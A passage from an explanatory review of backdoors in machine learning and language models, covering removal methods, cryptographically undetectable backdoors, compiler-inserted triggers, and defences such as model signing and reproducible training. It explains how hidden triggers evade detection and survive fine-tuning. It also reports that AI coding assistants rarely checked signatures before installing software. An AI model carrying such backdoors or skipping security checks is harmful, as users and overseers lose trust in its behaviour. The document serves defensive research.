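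*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that its version, Locphylax, works without knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's goal. The defender plants two backdoors that produce a neutral phrase, and adds a penalty that pulls their embeddings together in the model's last layer. An unknown backdoor tends to join the same cluster and produce the neutral phrase too. The defender then trains the model to answer normally when prompts contain the two known triggers. Across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the average attack success rate fell from 95–99% to 4.4%, with little change in accuracy. Plain fine-tuning left it at 41–90%.

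These results are hard to reconcile with the failures across different goals, but the main tests were on sentiment classification. In Lin and colleagues' example, the attacker's backdoor added "Aha" to the start of the answer. That is quite similar to the defender's neutral phrase, so the planted backdoors may have matched the unknown one better than they would in practice.

Other methods do the extra training outside the suspect model. In *Plato's Form* (2026), the defender collects pairs of clean and backdoored models, identifies how backdoors typically change the weights, and suppresses matching changes in the suspect model. This method beat six earlier defences on two models, but someone has to build the collection first. In *Lethe* (2025), the defender trains a benign model on a small clean dataset and merges its weights with the suspect model's.

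### When the defender's backdoor disappears and the attacker's remains

The approach failed most clearly on text-retrieval models, which find documents for an AI search agent. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) tried to purify retrieval models whose backdoors responded to the word "author". When a question contained this trigger, the model returned unhelpful documents and the agent's answers got worse. The researchers scored the answers by F1, which measures how closely an answer's words match the correct answer, from 0 to 100.

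They tested clean fine-tuning on 27,500 examples for 5 to 30 passes, and the same training after setting the smallest 30% of the weights to zero. They also adapted BPO, a defence that overwrites an unknown backdoor with the defender's own and then unlearns it. In one variant, the defender's trigger led to many different wrong documents, and in the other it always led to the same wrong document.

| Treatment | HotpotQA, no trigger | HotpotQA, trigger | TriviaQA, no trigger | TriviaQA, trigger |
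| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backdoored model before fine-tuning or pruning | 54.0 | 25.6 | – | – |
| Clean fine-tuning | 55.5 | 25.5 | 70.6 | 47.5 |
| 30% pruning and fine-tuning | 54.2 | 25.5 | 71.7 | 47.6 |
| Backdoored model before overwriting | 57.0 | 28.1 | 71.2 | 48.7 |
| Overwriting with many documents, then unlearning | 53.6 | 27.5 | 70.6 | 47.7 |
| Overwriting with one document, then unlearning | 56.0 | 26.0 | 71.0 | 48.0 |

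No treatment improved the answers to triggered questions, and longer training did not consistently help. In the single-document variant, Xu and colleagues also tested the defender's own backdoor on 512 training examples. The defender's document ranked first in 100% of them after overwriting and in 0% after unlearning. Unlearning had removed the defender's planted association but left the attacker's as strong as before.

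A defender who could test only their own trigger would have seen a perfect result, and the same could happen with the dummy backdoor or Locphylax. Xu and colleagues caution that BPO was designed for supervised image tasks and leave an effective version for retrieval to future work, so their result does not rule out a better adaptation.

### Editing the weights when the trigger is known

A defender who has identified the trigger can act more directly. Kim and colleagues' method, NEEDLE, changes the weights without any training. The defender records the model's average embeddings while it answers prompts with and without the trigger, and takes the difference as the backdoor direction b, scaled to length 1. If W is a matrix through which a layer writes its output, the simplest edit is

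W′ = W − b(bᵀW),

after which the layer can no longer write anything along b.

The difficulty is that b overlaps with the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests, so this edit also weakens refusals. On one Gemma backdoor, it raised the share of harmful answers by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE therefore identifies four refusal directions, removes their part from b to get a new direction u, and uses

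W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖².

An invented two-dimensional example shows the difference. Let the refusal direction be (1, 0) and the backdoor direction b be (0.6, 0.8), and suppose a layer writes (2, 1). Its component along b is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The simple edit subtracts 2b and leaves (0.8, −0.6), so the refusal component drops from 2 to 0.8. NEEDLE subtracts a multiple of u = (0, 0.8) and leaves (2, −1.5). Both edits reduce the component along b to zero, but NEEDLE keeps the refusal component at 2.

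NEEDLE applies this edit layer by layer, with a small correction for the effects of earlier edits. In the Gemma example, it kept the increase in harmful answers to 5.8 points. Across all six backdoors, average ASR fell from about 99% to 1.7% on Gemma and 5.0% on Qwen, and the models lost less than 1% of their performance on general tests. Backdoors that cause refusals were the hardest to remove, with an ASR of up to 15.5% remaining on Qwen, because the direction to remove is close to the one for refusal. A low ASR after such an edit may not last, since Fu and Gao restored a backdoor with one pass of training after removing a single direction.

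Kim and colleagues also tested the obvious alternative of fine-tuning the model on prompts that contain the real trigger, paired with normal answers. In image classifiers, training on the real trigger was the most dependable remedy. Here it reduced the success rate of the refusal backdoors to about 0.5%, but a backdoor that inserted a secret key into code still worked 84% to 92% of the time, probably because the training prompts were general instructions and this backdoor was active only when the model was writing code. The defender therefore needed to know the trigger and also train on it in the setting where the attacker meant it to work.

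## Backdoors hidden by cryptography

The removal methods described so far need something the defender can find, such as a visible branch, unusual neurons or a working trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that an attacker can hide some backdoors so well that finding them would require breaking modern cryptography. Earlier attackers had shown only that their backdoors escaped particular detectors.

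The paper's example is a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on held-out applications. But the company keeps a secret key that lets it change a few unimportant digits in any application so that the model approves it. The company can sell this service to applicants.

The proofs cover two levels of access. With query access, the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions. With full access, it also has every weight and the training data. At either level, a backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. An efficient algorithm's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, which rules out trying every possible key.

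### A trigger that works like a signature

The backdoor for query access uses a digital signature scheme, which has two keys. The holder of the private key can sign any message. Anyone with the public key can check a signature but cannot forge one.

The attacker adds a small signature checker to the model. The checker treats part of each input as a message and the rest as its signature. On a loan application, the message might be the applicant's name, income and address, and the signature might be spread over the last digits of several long number fields. The digits on an ordinary application will almost never form a valid signature, but the attacker can compute the right digits for a paying customer. The checker then overrides the model's decision.

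Every application needs a different signature, so there is no single trigger to find. Even someone who has seen many triggered applications cannot produce a new one. The method works on any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, as most of cryptography already does. Even with access to the weights, no efficient search can find any input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree.

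This defeats ordinary unlearning, because the defender cannot reconstruct a trigger to train against. A defender who caught one triggered application could train on it, but the attacker can prepare for that. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed how to rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that gradient descent (the standard training method) never changes it. If a network stored three copies of each weight and used the middle value, changing one copy would not affect the error, so training would adjust nothing. A defender would probably notice that training did nothing, but the backdoor would remain.

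Excision is more promising. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues did not try to hide the checker from someone reading the weights, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) describes it as easy to find that way. Deleting it restores the original model. The checker contains only the public key, so the defender cannot create a real trigger to test the repair, but can still confirm that the outputs on ordinary inputs have not changed.

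### Encrypted circuits in transformers

Draguns and colleagues (2024) brought this idea to language models in *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*. They compiled cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights, so that no efficient search can find an input that triggers the backdoor, even with full access to the model. The adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* would therefore have no triggering prompts to train on.

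The guarantee covers only how hard it is to elicit the behaviour. Eggen and colleagues note that the design does not make the backdoor undetectable to someone with full access to the model, so a defender who recognised the compiled circuit could try to cut it out without knowing the trigger. The attacker also has to write the weights directly, which a supplier of finished models can do but someone who can only add examples to the training data cannot.

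### Backdoors in the random numbers

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that backdoors in two families of simple networks can be undetectable even to someone with full access to the network. Networks in both families have a single hidden layer with random weights, and training changes only what comes after that layer.

In the Random Fourier Features family, the network's decision is the sign of

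Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)),

where x is the input, the gᵢ and bᵢ are random, and training sets the wᵢ. The attacker uses the agreed data and training method but tampers with the random numbers gᵢ. They look ordinary, but for a secret vector k, every product gᵢ·k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to the input therefore shifts each cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign. If three weighted cosines were 0.9, −0.3 and 0.4, their sum would change from 1.0 to −1.0 and the decision would flip.

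Distinguishing these numbers from honestly drawn ones is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which also underlie encryption designed to resist quantum computers. In the other family, which uses ReLU in its hidden layer, the attacker draws weights that vary slightly more along a secret direction involving only a few inputs. Detecting the extra variation is a problem called sparse PCA, which researchers believe is hard.

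The full-access proof covers only these two families, which Childress and colleagues don't mention when they describe the result as undetectable edits to a model's weights. The attacker chooses the random numbers before training, rather than editing finished weights as their description suggests.

Excision and pruning have no target here, since there is no added circuit and no efficient test can identify the weights responsible. A defender could still remove an undetectable backdoor by drawing fresh random numbers and training again. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues left open whether these backdoors survive further training. A client who outsources the training could also supply the random numbers and require the trainer to prove it used them. Providing that proof would take the trainer considerably more work than ordinary training, and it wouldn't help a client who also relies on the trainer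 to design the method.

Outsiders can also exploit this kind of backdoor more easily than the signature version. The attacker adds the same key k to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get k. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in the Random Fourier Features version, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger manipulations than the key provides.

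### Attempts on deeper networks

Bogdanov and colleagues designed a backdoor that does give its owner an advantage. It works in deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix A that compresses n input numbers into m. The inputs must be whole numbers, and the later layers must roughly preserve differences between inputs. The attacker picks a secret vector z of +1s and −1s, then draws each row of A so that its product with z is almost zero. Since

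A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax,

the network gives nearly the same output for x and x + z. The attacker can't choose the output, but can make two different inputs look alike.

This backdoor is statistically undetectable, so even unlimited computing power hardly helps to detect it. Ignoring logarithmic factors, no test can beat guessing by more than about √(m/n), so the guarantee is weak unless the first layer compresses heavily. In tests with 100 inputs, the first layer shrank the secret vector to a length of about 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three search algorithms without the secret found vectors that shrank only to between 0.03 and 0.13. But the proof doesn't cover these tests, because when the secret vector shrinks that much, the layer's matrix is no longer statistically close to an honest one. Bogdanov and colleagues say only that telling the two apart may still be computationally infeasible.

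Two other groups adapted the sparse PCA idea to standard image classifiers. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) compute a faint image pattern that shifts the network's internal features along a secret direction. They then alter the last layers so that this shift pushes the answer towards the target class, and mask the changes with random noise. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate (ASR) was 93.5% to 99.6% across three network designs, and clean accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 points. Three detectors, including Neural Cleanse, did little better than guessing. Fine-tuning lowered the ASR in some settings but not reliably.

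Their proof compares the backdoored model with the original model plus noise, not with the original. They argue that the noisy model gives the same answers as the original, so any sound detector must accept it as clean. Eggen and colleagues object that honest training does not produce such models. This matters in practice because the proof does not rule out rejecting every model that shows signs of added noise, although a buyer who did so would turn away some harmless ones.

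Eggen and colleagues instead strengthen a direction the network already uses to tell two classes apart. They conjecture that this is undetectable but have no proof. Across 16 combinations of network, dataset and class pair, the attack succeeded about 93% of the time on average. Pruning until accuracy had fallen by 5 points reduced this to about 88%, and Neural Cleanse detected none of the backdoors. But the same triggers also worked about 53% of the time on models without the backdoor. Much of the attack's success therefore comes from the ordinary weakness of image classifiers to small, carefully chosen changes, which removing a backdoor would not fix. Eggen and colleagues also accept that enough fine-tuning would remove their backdoor.

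A more general approach uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that its code reveals almost nothing about how it works. Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) used it to extend full-access undetectability to a broader class of networks and to language models. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this far from practical and point out that the honest models in the comparison must also contain obfuscated circuits.

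### Why poisoned labels cannot hide a cryptographic trigger

Most of the backdoors in earlier sections came from poisoned training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that an attacker who works only through the labels of that data cannot cryptographically protect the trigger rule, the test for which inputs count as triggers.

To plant the backdoor through training, the attacker must get the model to learn the rule from labelled examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too. The attacker therefore can't use training to plant a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn.

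Kaneko tested this on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1023 as inputs. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, it was a trigger if a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1024. The attacker and the defender had the same number of labelled examples. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

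| Trigger rule | Backdoored model, training examples | Backdoored model, new examples | Defender's model, new examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Hard | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the hard rule, the backdoored models memorised most of their training examples but did not generalise to new ones, so the attacker had no usable backdoor.

The result is of limited use to defenders, who rarely have thousands of labelled triggers. Kaneko also tried generating them with Piccolo, a method that searches a backdoored model for likely trigger strings. This worked well when the trigger combined up to eight strings, though it usually took about three times as many examples as true labels did. With ten strings, most attempts failed. The proof also doesn't cover attacks that tailor the training inputs to the secret rule, and it concerns learning the rule, not removing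 the backdoor. It does mean that cryptography is not the reason poisoned-data backdoors such as those in *Sleeper Agents* persist.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who can't find a backdoor can still try to stop it from working. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analysed one method, averaging the model's answers over many slightly altered copies of the input. This works if the alterations are larger than the change that triggers the backdoor, but an attacker who knows how large the alterations are can design a backdoor that needs a larger change.

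In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) avoid this weakness by querying the model far from the suspicious input. They compare this to washing hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them. The defender needs only query access, so it doesn't matter how well the attacker has hidden the backdoor. The guarantee requires the task to have a simple mathematical structure and the model to be accurate on nearly all inputs. The defender can check that accuracy with a small random sample.

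The easiest case is a task where the right answer is close to a linear function of the inputs. To get a safe answer for an input x*, the defender picks two random points on a straight line with x*, runs the model on them, and extrapolates from the two outputs to x*. The points are chosen so that each one, taken alone, is a typical random input. The attacker can corrupt only a small share of such inputs without reducing the model's accuracy too much, so most queries miss the backdoor. The defender repeats the procedure many times and takes the median of the results.

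Suppose the two points lie 8 and 10 units from x*, and the model's answers there are 20 and 24. The line rises by 2 per unit, so the answer at x* is 20 − 16 = 4. If the second answer were 24.1, the result would be 3.6, so an error of 0.1 would grow to 0.4.

The main drawback is this growth in error, which worsens as the number of inputs n increases. To guarantee an answer within δ, the basic method needs a model that is accurate to within δ/(20n) on nearly all inputs. With 100 inputs and δ = 1, that is 0.0005. However, the defender needs no new labelled data, and the number of queries does not depend on n. If the noise in the true labels is harmless, an improved version reduces the growth slightly and prevents the attacker from pushing the average answer up or down.

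The method also works for polynomials of degree d, using d + 1 points on each line, but the error can then grow by a factor of about (nd²)^d, where n is the number of inputs. For 100 inputs and degree 2, that factor is 160,000, ignoring constant factors.

For some yes-or-no tasks, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues can build a clean model instead of correcting one answer at a time. If each input is coded as +1 or −1, the correct answer is a weighted sum of patterns, each the product of some of the inputs. The method applies when every pattern that matters has a weight of at least a threshold τ, as in shallow decision trees. The defender queries the suspect model to find the patterns with noticeable weight, then estimates their true weights from fresh labelled examples, which gives any false pattern a weight near zero. An attacker cannot hide an important pattern without making the model visibly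 inaccurate.

The suspect model's error must be no more than about τ². For decision trees with n inputs and depth log n, the limit is around 1/n², or about 1 in 10,000 for 100 inputs. For these trees, cleaning a model takes far less computation than any known way of learning one from random examples.

These guarantees all assume that inputs are spread evenly over all possible inputs, which photographs and sentences are not. Nobody has shown that recognising traffic signs or answering questions has the structure these methods need. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could one day work on real systems.

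## What signing a model and its build steps guarantees

An attacker can still add a backdoor to a clean model before it reaches the user. Someone with access to the download site could replace the weights, or retrain a purified model on a few triggered images until its old backdoor works again. Model signing lets the recipient detect such changes. It does not check how the model behaves, so a signature's usefulness depends on how well the signer knows the model.

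### From file hashes to a signature

The main open-source tool for signing models is model-signing, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues announced version 1.0 in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (April 2025). OpenSSF later turned the signature format into a separate specification, OMS, so that others could write compatible tools.

Signing and checking take five steps:

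1. The publisher's software computes a hash of each file. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one bit of the file changes. With a standard method such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to make a second file with the same hash.
2. The software lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the publisher's private key and saves the signature in a separate file next to the model.
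4. The recipient's software checks that the signature on the manifest is valid and comes from the expected signer.
5. It then hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest. It accepts the model only if they all match.

A model usually consists of several files, such as weights, settings and the tokenizer, so one signature covers them all. If the publisher signed each file separately, users could mix files from different versions without noticing, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out.

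*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing a model as soon as possible after training, because an insider could alter it before release. It also recommends checking the signature after download and ideally again just before loading the model.

### Linking a signature to an identity

A publisher who uses the same private key for years has to protect it, because anyone who steals it can sign malicious models. Sigstore, a public signing service, avoids this by using each key only once. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) describe the process in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*:

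1. The publisher's software creates a new pair of keys, one private and one public.
2. The publisher logs in through a provider such as Google or Microsoft, which issues a token confirming their identity.
3. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate that links the public key to that identity. The certificate typically expires after 10 minutes.
4. The software signs the manifest and sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, a public log to which Sigstore can add entries but from which it cannot quietly remove them. Rekor returns a proof that the log contains the new entry.
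5. The publisher releases the signature, certificate and proof with the model, and no longer needs the private key.

Recipients can still check the signature after the certificate expires, because the log entry shows when the signing took place.

The log also helps if an attacker takes over the publisher's account. The attacker could then get a genuine certificate and sign a malicious model, and the signature would pass every check, but the log would contain an entry that the publisher did not make. The documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1* therefore advises publishers to watch the log for unexpected uses of their identity. The log reveals the attack only if someone is watching it, and only after the attacker has signed the model.

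*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, explains that the format works with ordinary keys and company certificates as well as Sigstore. Keys and certificates suit organisations that already have a signing system, but they do not come with Sigstore's public log.

### What the check catches and misses

Suppose a company publishes a traffic sign classifier and signs it as models@signs.example. A customer downloads the model and tells the checking software to expect that identity. The table shows three things that could have gone wrong.

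| What happened | Do the files match the manifest? | Is the signature valid? | Is the signer the expected one? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An attacker changed the weights after signing | No | Yes | Yes | Rejected |
| A stranger substituted another model and signed it | Yes | Yes | No | Rejected |
| The company signed a model that already had a backdoor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Accepted |

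Changing a signed model's weights changes their hash, so it no longer matches the one in the manifest. An attacker could update the manifest, but that would invalidate the signature. Red Hat demonstrated the check by signing Granite, an IBM language model, and then deleting its configuration file. The tool reported a signature mismatch. The same check would detect retuning that restores a purified model's backdoor, but not altered inputs that reactivate it, because those leave the files unchanged.

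In the second case, the stranger's signature is valid, and the check fails only because the customer specified whose signature to expect. A familiar model name does not establish who published the model. Mihai Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's AI working group, says in OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026) that Meta is one of several publishers of "Llama" models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Some of the others are security researchers who uploaded malicious models to show that users cannot rely on the name.

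The third model passes because nobody changed it after the company signed it. The company may have trained it on poisoned data without knowing, or built it from someone else's backdoored model. A malicious trainer, like the one in the original stop sign example, could also sign its own work. CoSAI acknowledges that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

The backdoored model's signature stays valid even after the company repairs the classifier and signs the new version, so an attacker who controls the download server can keep supplying the old one. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) describes this problem. The customer can prevent it by specifying the exact hash they expect, or by checking the model's name and version as well as its signer. The loading software must also reject unsigned models, because otherwise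 an attacker could delete the signature file.

A signature protects only the files listed in its manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that uses the templates and configuration files around a model. Publishers often sign the weights or the software package but leave these files unsigned because users expect to edit them. An attacker can then change the model's behaviour without altering any signed file.

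### The argument for signing

Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that attackers are already exploiting the way people share models. They cite 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, which would have let attackers upload models under other people's names, and more than a hundred malicious models on the site. They doubt that technical measures can prevent such attacks, because many of the attacks rely on deceiving people, so they aim to make tampering detectable instead. With signatures in a public log, users can confirm that they have the same version as everyone else, and publishers can notice releases they did not make.

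They also present the opposing view that open models have more urgent problems, the tools are changing too fast, and any workable solution would cost too much. They answer the objection about changing tools by proposing that sites such as Hugging Face add signing to their upload process, which would not require changes to training software.

Their measurements largely remove the concern that signing takes too long. On a server with 128 virtual processors, hashing and signing the 14 GB of files for a small Gemma model took 1.4 seconds. The 2,276 GB of files for Llama-3.1-405B took 32 minutes, nearly all of it spent hashing. Checking a signature added only about 6 milliseconds to the hashing time.

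Kliukovkin found that hashing a 140 GB download as the data arrived added less than 0.1% to the delivery time. Hashing the files after the download added 53%, because the computer had to read them all from disk again.

The objection about urgency is harder to dismiss for backdoors because most of the attacks in the removal experiments inserted the backdoor during training, before a publisher would sign the finished model. Signing addresses the separate problem of someone replacing or changing the model afterwards.

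### Provenance records and levels of assurance

A publisher can also cover earlier stages by signing a provenance record, which lists the data, code and tools used to build the model. For the traffic sign classifier, the record might contain hashes of the training images, the training script and any base model, and the compiler's version and settings.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework that grades how carefully developers protect and document the build process for ordinary software. Google (2023) proposed using it with Sigstore for AI models. Meiklejohn and colleagues explain that training code corresponds to source code, training data is one of the dependencies, and training is the build.

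CoSAI sets out three levels of assurance for models in a paper its board approved in September 2025. The last column of the table applies these levels to backdoors.

| Level | What the publisher signs | How it helps with a backdoor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Basic integrity | The model's files | Recipients can detect changes made after signing |
| 2. Lineage | Links to the models and other components it came from | If a base model turns out to have a backdoor, users can find the models built on it |
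| 3. Structured records | Details of development, test results and compliance | Software can automatically reject a model trained on data the user does not trust |

At every level, the recipient relies on the signer's honesty, because a publisher can sign a false provenance record. CoSAI responds that the signature identifies who made the claim, so recipients can stop trusting a publisher they catch lying. This helps when investigating an incident, but does little to protect those who use the model before the lie is discovered.

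The tools for levels 2 and 3 are still incomplete. In July 2026, Maruseac told OpenSSF that each signature file can hold only one kind of statement, so a model with a long history could need dozens of files. His group plans to combine the statements into one file in version 2, but it is still discussing the format, partly because one proposed design would let someone delete a single statement from the file.

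Meiklejohn and colleagues also designed a way to make claims about training data without publishing it. The trainer publishes a short cryptographic commitment to the dataset, and can later prove that an item was or was not in it. Committing to 100 million items took 96 seconds, and each proof took microseconds. A defender could use this to check for a known poisoned image, but would not know which item to ask about when looking for an unknown one. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge that the method also does not prove that the model was trained on the committed dataset.

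### Rebuilding a model to check it

A reproducible build reduces the need to trust the publisher's record, because an independent person can repeat the build with the same inputs and check that the result is identical, bit for bit. Debian's developers have made more than 96% of the operating system's packages reproducible in continuous tests on one common type of processor.

Liu and Tsai (2026) tested how far signing works for AI models in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*. People who run language models on their own computers usually download a quantized copy, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. Often someone other than the original developer makes this copy, and that person could add a backdoor and sign the result. The developer's signature would not expose the backdoor because it covers the original files.

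Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories for GGUF, a common format for quantized models. Of these, 198 contained model files.

| Information needed for a rebuild | Repositories that provide it |
| --- | --- |
| Original weights and any calibration data | 148 of 198 |
| Version of the quantization software | 19 of 198 |
| Full build environment (compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings) | 0 of 198 |

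So none of the repositories recorded everything needed for an exact rebuild. The count of 148 is generous, because it includes repositories that only point to a base model with public weights.

Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight files from four repositories. The published descriptions were enough to recreate only one. After they added the missing compiler setting and the number format of each group of weights, they matched seven of the eight on an x86 processor and five on an ARM processor.

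The compiler setting controls whether the processor rounds after each operation or only once at the end when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The results sometimes differ slightly. In a separate test, making every computer round after each operation produced identical files on both platforms for all four types of quantization. This had almost no effect on the quality of the model tested, so publishers could adopt the setting with little loss of quality.

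A successful rebuild shows only that the weights were quantized as stated. If the original weights contain a backdoor, the rebuilt copy will contain it too. A rebuild also won't reveal a compromised compiler if both people use it, because their files will contain the same malicious branch and match. At least one of them therefore needs a compiler from an independent source.

The defender can also compare the model's intermediate representation (IR) before and after compilation, but must account for every added operation, as when comparing a graph with a trusted reference. Comparing hashes doesn't work because even an uncompromised compiler merges and rearranges operations to make the model faster.

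Signing both versions preserves the evidence for this comparison, but someone still has to make the comparison. Measurements of how reliably it exposes a planted branch are hard to find. Liu and Tsai ran the closest available test, but they compared the finished weights of rebuilt models, not their intermediate representation (IR).

### Why training is hard to repeat exactly

Rebuilding a model from its training data is much harder than repeating a quantization. Computers round most results, so the order in which they add numbers affects the answer. Suppose a computer that keeps four digits adds 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1,000 + 0.4, the result rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 0.4 leaves it at 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001.

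Training involves many such additions, and different types of graphics processor (GPU) split them up differently. The small differences that result feed into later training steps and can grow. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) explains that models trained on two types of GPU can have similar overall accuracy but give very different predictions. Settings that make training repeatable on one type of GPU do not remove the differences between types. An auditor who retrains a model and gets different weights therefore can't tell whether the cause is rounding or a backdoor.

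Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) solved this in *OPEN-1B* for a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. They fixed the order of every addition, the rounding rules, the random numbers and the order of the training data. They trained the model on 400 billion tokens and released the data, the code and the weights from every 100th step. Anyone can replay a training step on a single computer, including one with an Apple or Intel-type processor, and compare the result bit for bit.

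Donaghy and colleagues report that reproducible training takes about five times as long as optimised training with PyTorch, a standard AI library. That figure leaves out hashing the model's state at every step, which they did during the actual run. With hashing, their measurements on six servers give a slowdown of about 6.7 times. They saved time by using 8-bit numbers, but the model learned slightly less well than a 16-bit PyTorch version. Reproducible training with 16-bit numbers was almost nine times slower than PyTorch, even without hashing.

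Replaying the whole run on one machine is impractical, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check different steps. Together they would need to cover all 80,957 steps, because the audit would miss tampering in any step it skipped. A complete audit would rule out secret training data. Earlier approximate checks could miss such data because a backdoor may need only a few examples. Even a complete audit would not reveal poisoned examples in the published data, which, at 400 billion tokens, is too large for anyone to read through.

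At least one leading developer has made its training repeatable. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training system for DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese language model, as deterministic from end to end. This should help the developer find unexplained changes in its runs, but outsiders would also need the data, the code and probably the same hardware to repeat a run.

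### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA has gone furthest in signing models. It has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The catalogue marks signed models with a badge, and users can check the signatures with the OpenSSF tool. NVIDIA does not say how many models it has signed or how many users check the signatures.

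OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes a prototype that automatically signs models during upload to Kaggle, Google's site for sharing data and models. In July 2026, Maruseac told OpenSSF that Kaggle's upload software creates the signature and Kaggle's servers check it. He gave no figures for how many models this covers.

Hugging Face lets publishers sign each change they make to a repository with a key they manage themselves. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 that found such signatures on fewer than 2% of Hugging Face models. There seems to be no more recent count. For comparison, *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.6% of 5.9 billion recorded changes to ordinary software.

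Experience with ordinary software suggests that publishers rarely sign their work unless they have to or the process is automatic. Maven Central, a major source of Java packages, requires signatures. The Python Package Index made them optional, and few publishers used them. Users could not verify a significant share of the signatures that did exist, and the index dropped support for them in 2023.

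Even less is known about how often people check model signatures. Kliukovkin reports that checking a model when a server downloads it is still a manual step. Red Hat offers a tool that checks models on cloud servers, but administrators have to set it up. Kliukovkin has proposed building a check into KServe, a widely used system for running models. KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal in July 2026. Maruseac hopes that libraries such as PyTorch will eventually refuse to load a model whose signature fails the check.

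The best direct measurement of how often signatures are checked concerns software packages. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) reports on 2,114 trials in which AI assistants installed research software. The assistants opened a signature or similar security information in 16 trials and verified it in none. More expensive models did no better, so the study recommends building the check into the software that runs the assistant.

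### Whether signing reduces attacks

No published study appears to have measured how much signing lowers the success rate of backdoor attacks. The closest is *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, which argues that its attack would fail if the publisher signed every file, including the templates, and the user checked them all each time the model ran. This conclusion follows from how signatures work, but the paper does not report it as an experimental result.

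An ordinary attack success rate would not be very informative for signing, because changing a signed file always fails if the recipient checks the signature properly, and the signature makes no difference if the backdoor was there before signing. Researchers could usefully measure how many recipients check. If 5% of a model's users verified its signature, an attacker who replaced the files would still reach the other 95%, at least until one of the 5% warned the others.

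## Backdoors added after the model has been checked

A developer who has cleaned a model still has to export it, compile it and install it on a device. Each step produces new files or machine code and gives an attacker another chance to add a backdoor. A signature covers only the files that existed when the publisher signed, so whether it helps depends on which step the attacker chooses.

### A compiler that adds the branch

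In *ImpNet* (2022), Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues altered TVM, a widely used open-source compiler for neural networks. A developer who gives the altered compiler a clean model gets back machine code with an extra branch. The branch checks each input for a trigger and, if it finds one, replaces the model's answer with the attacker's. The training data, weights and model definition stay clean, so inspecting them does not reveal the backdoor.

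The image trigger is a 10×10-pixel patch in a low-contrast part of the picture. In each of the three colour channels, every pixel either equals a reference value or differs from it very slightly, and the pattern of these differences is secret. The pattern has 10 × 10 × 3 = 300 yes-or-no choices, or 300 bits of entropy (a measure of how hard something is to guess). A defender who knew the scheme but not the pattern would have about 10⁹⁰ patterns to try. A person looking at the picture would see nothing unusual.

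The text trigger is the spacing between repeated words, such as seven gaps of one to nine words between uses of "and". Seven such gaps allow only 9⁷, or about 4.8 million, patterns (22 bits), but Clifford and colleagues searched all of Wikipedia for theirs and found no match. A variant uses blank braille characters that look like spaces, but a filter for unusual characters would catch it.

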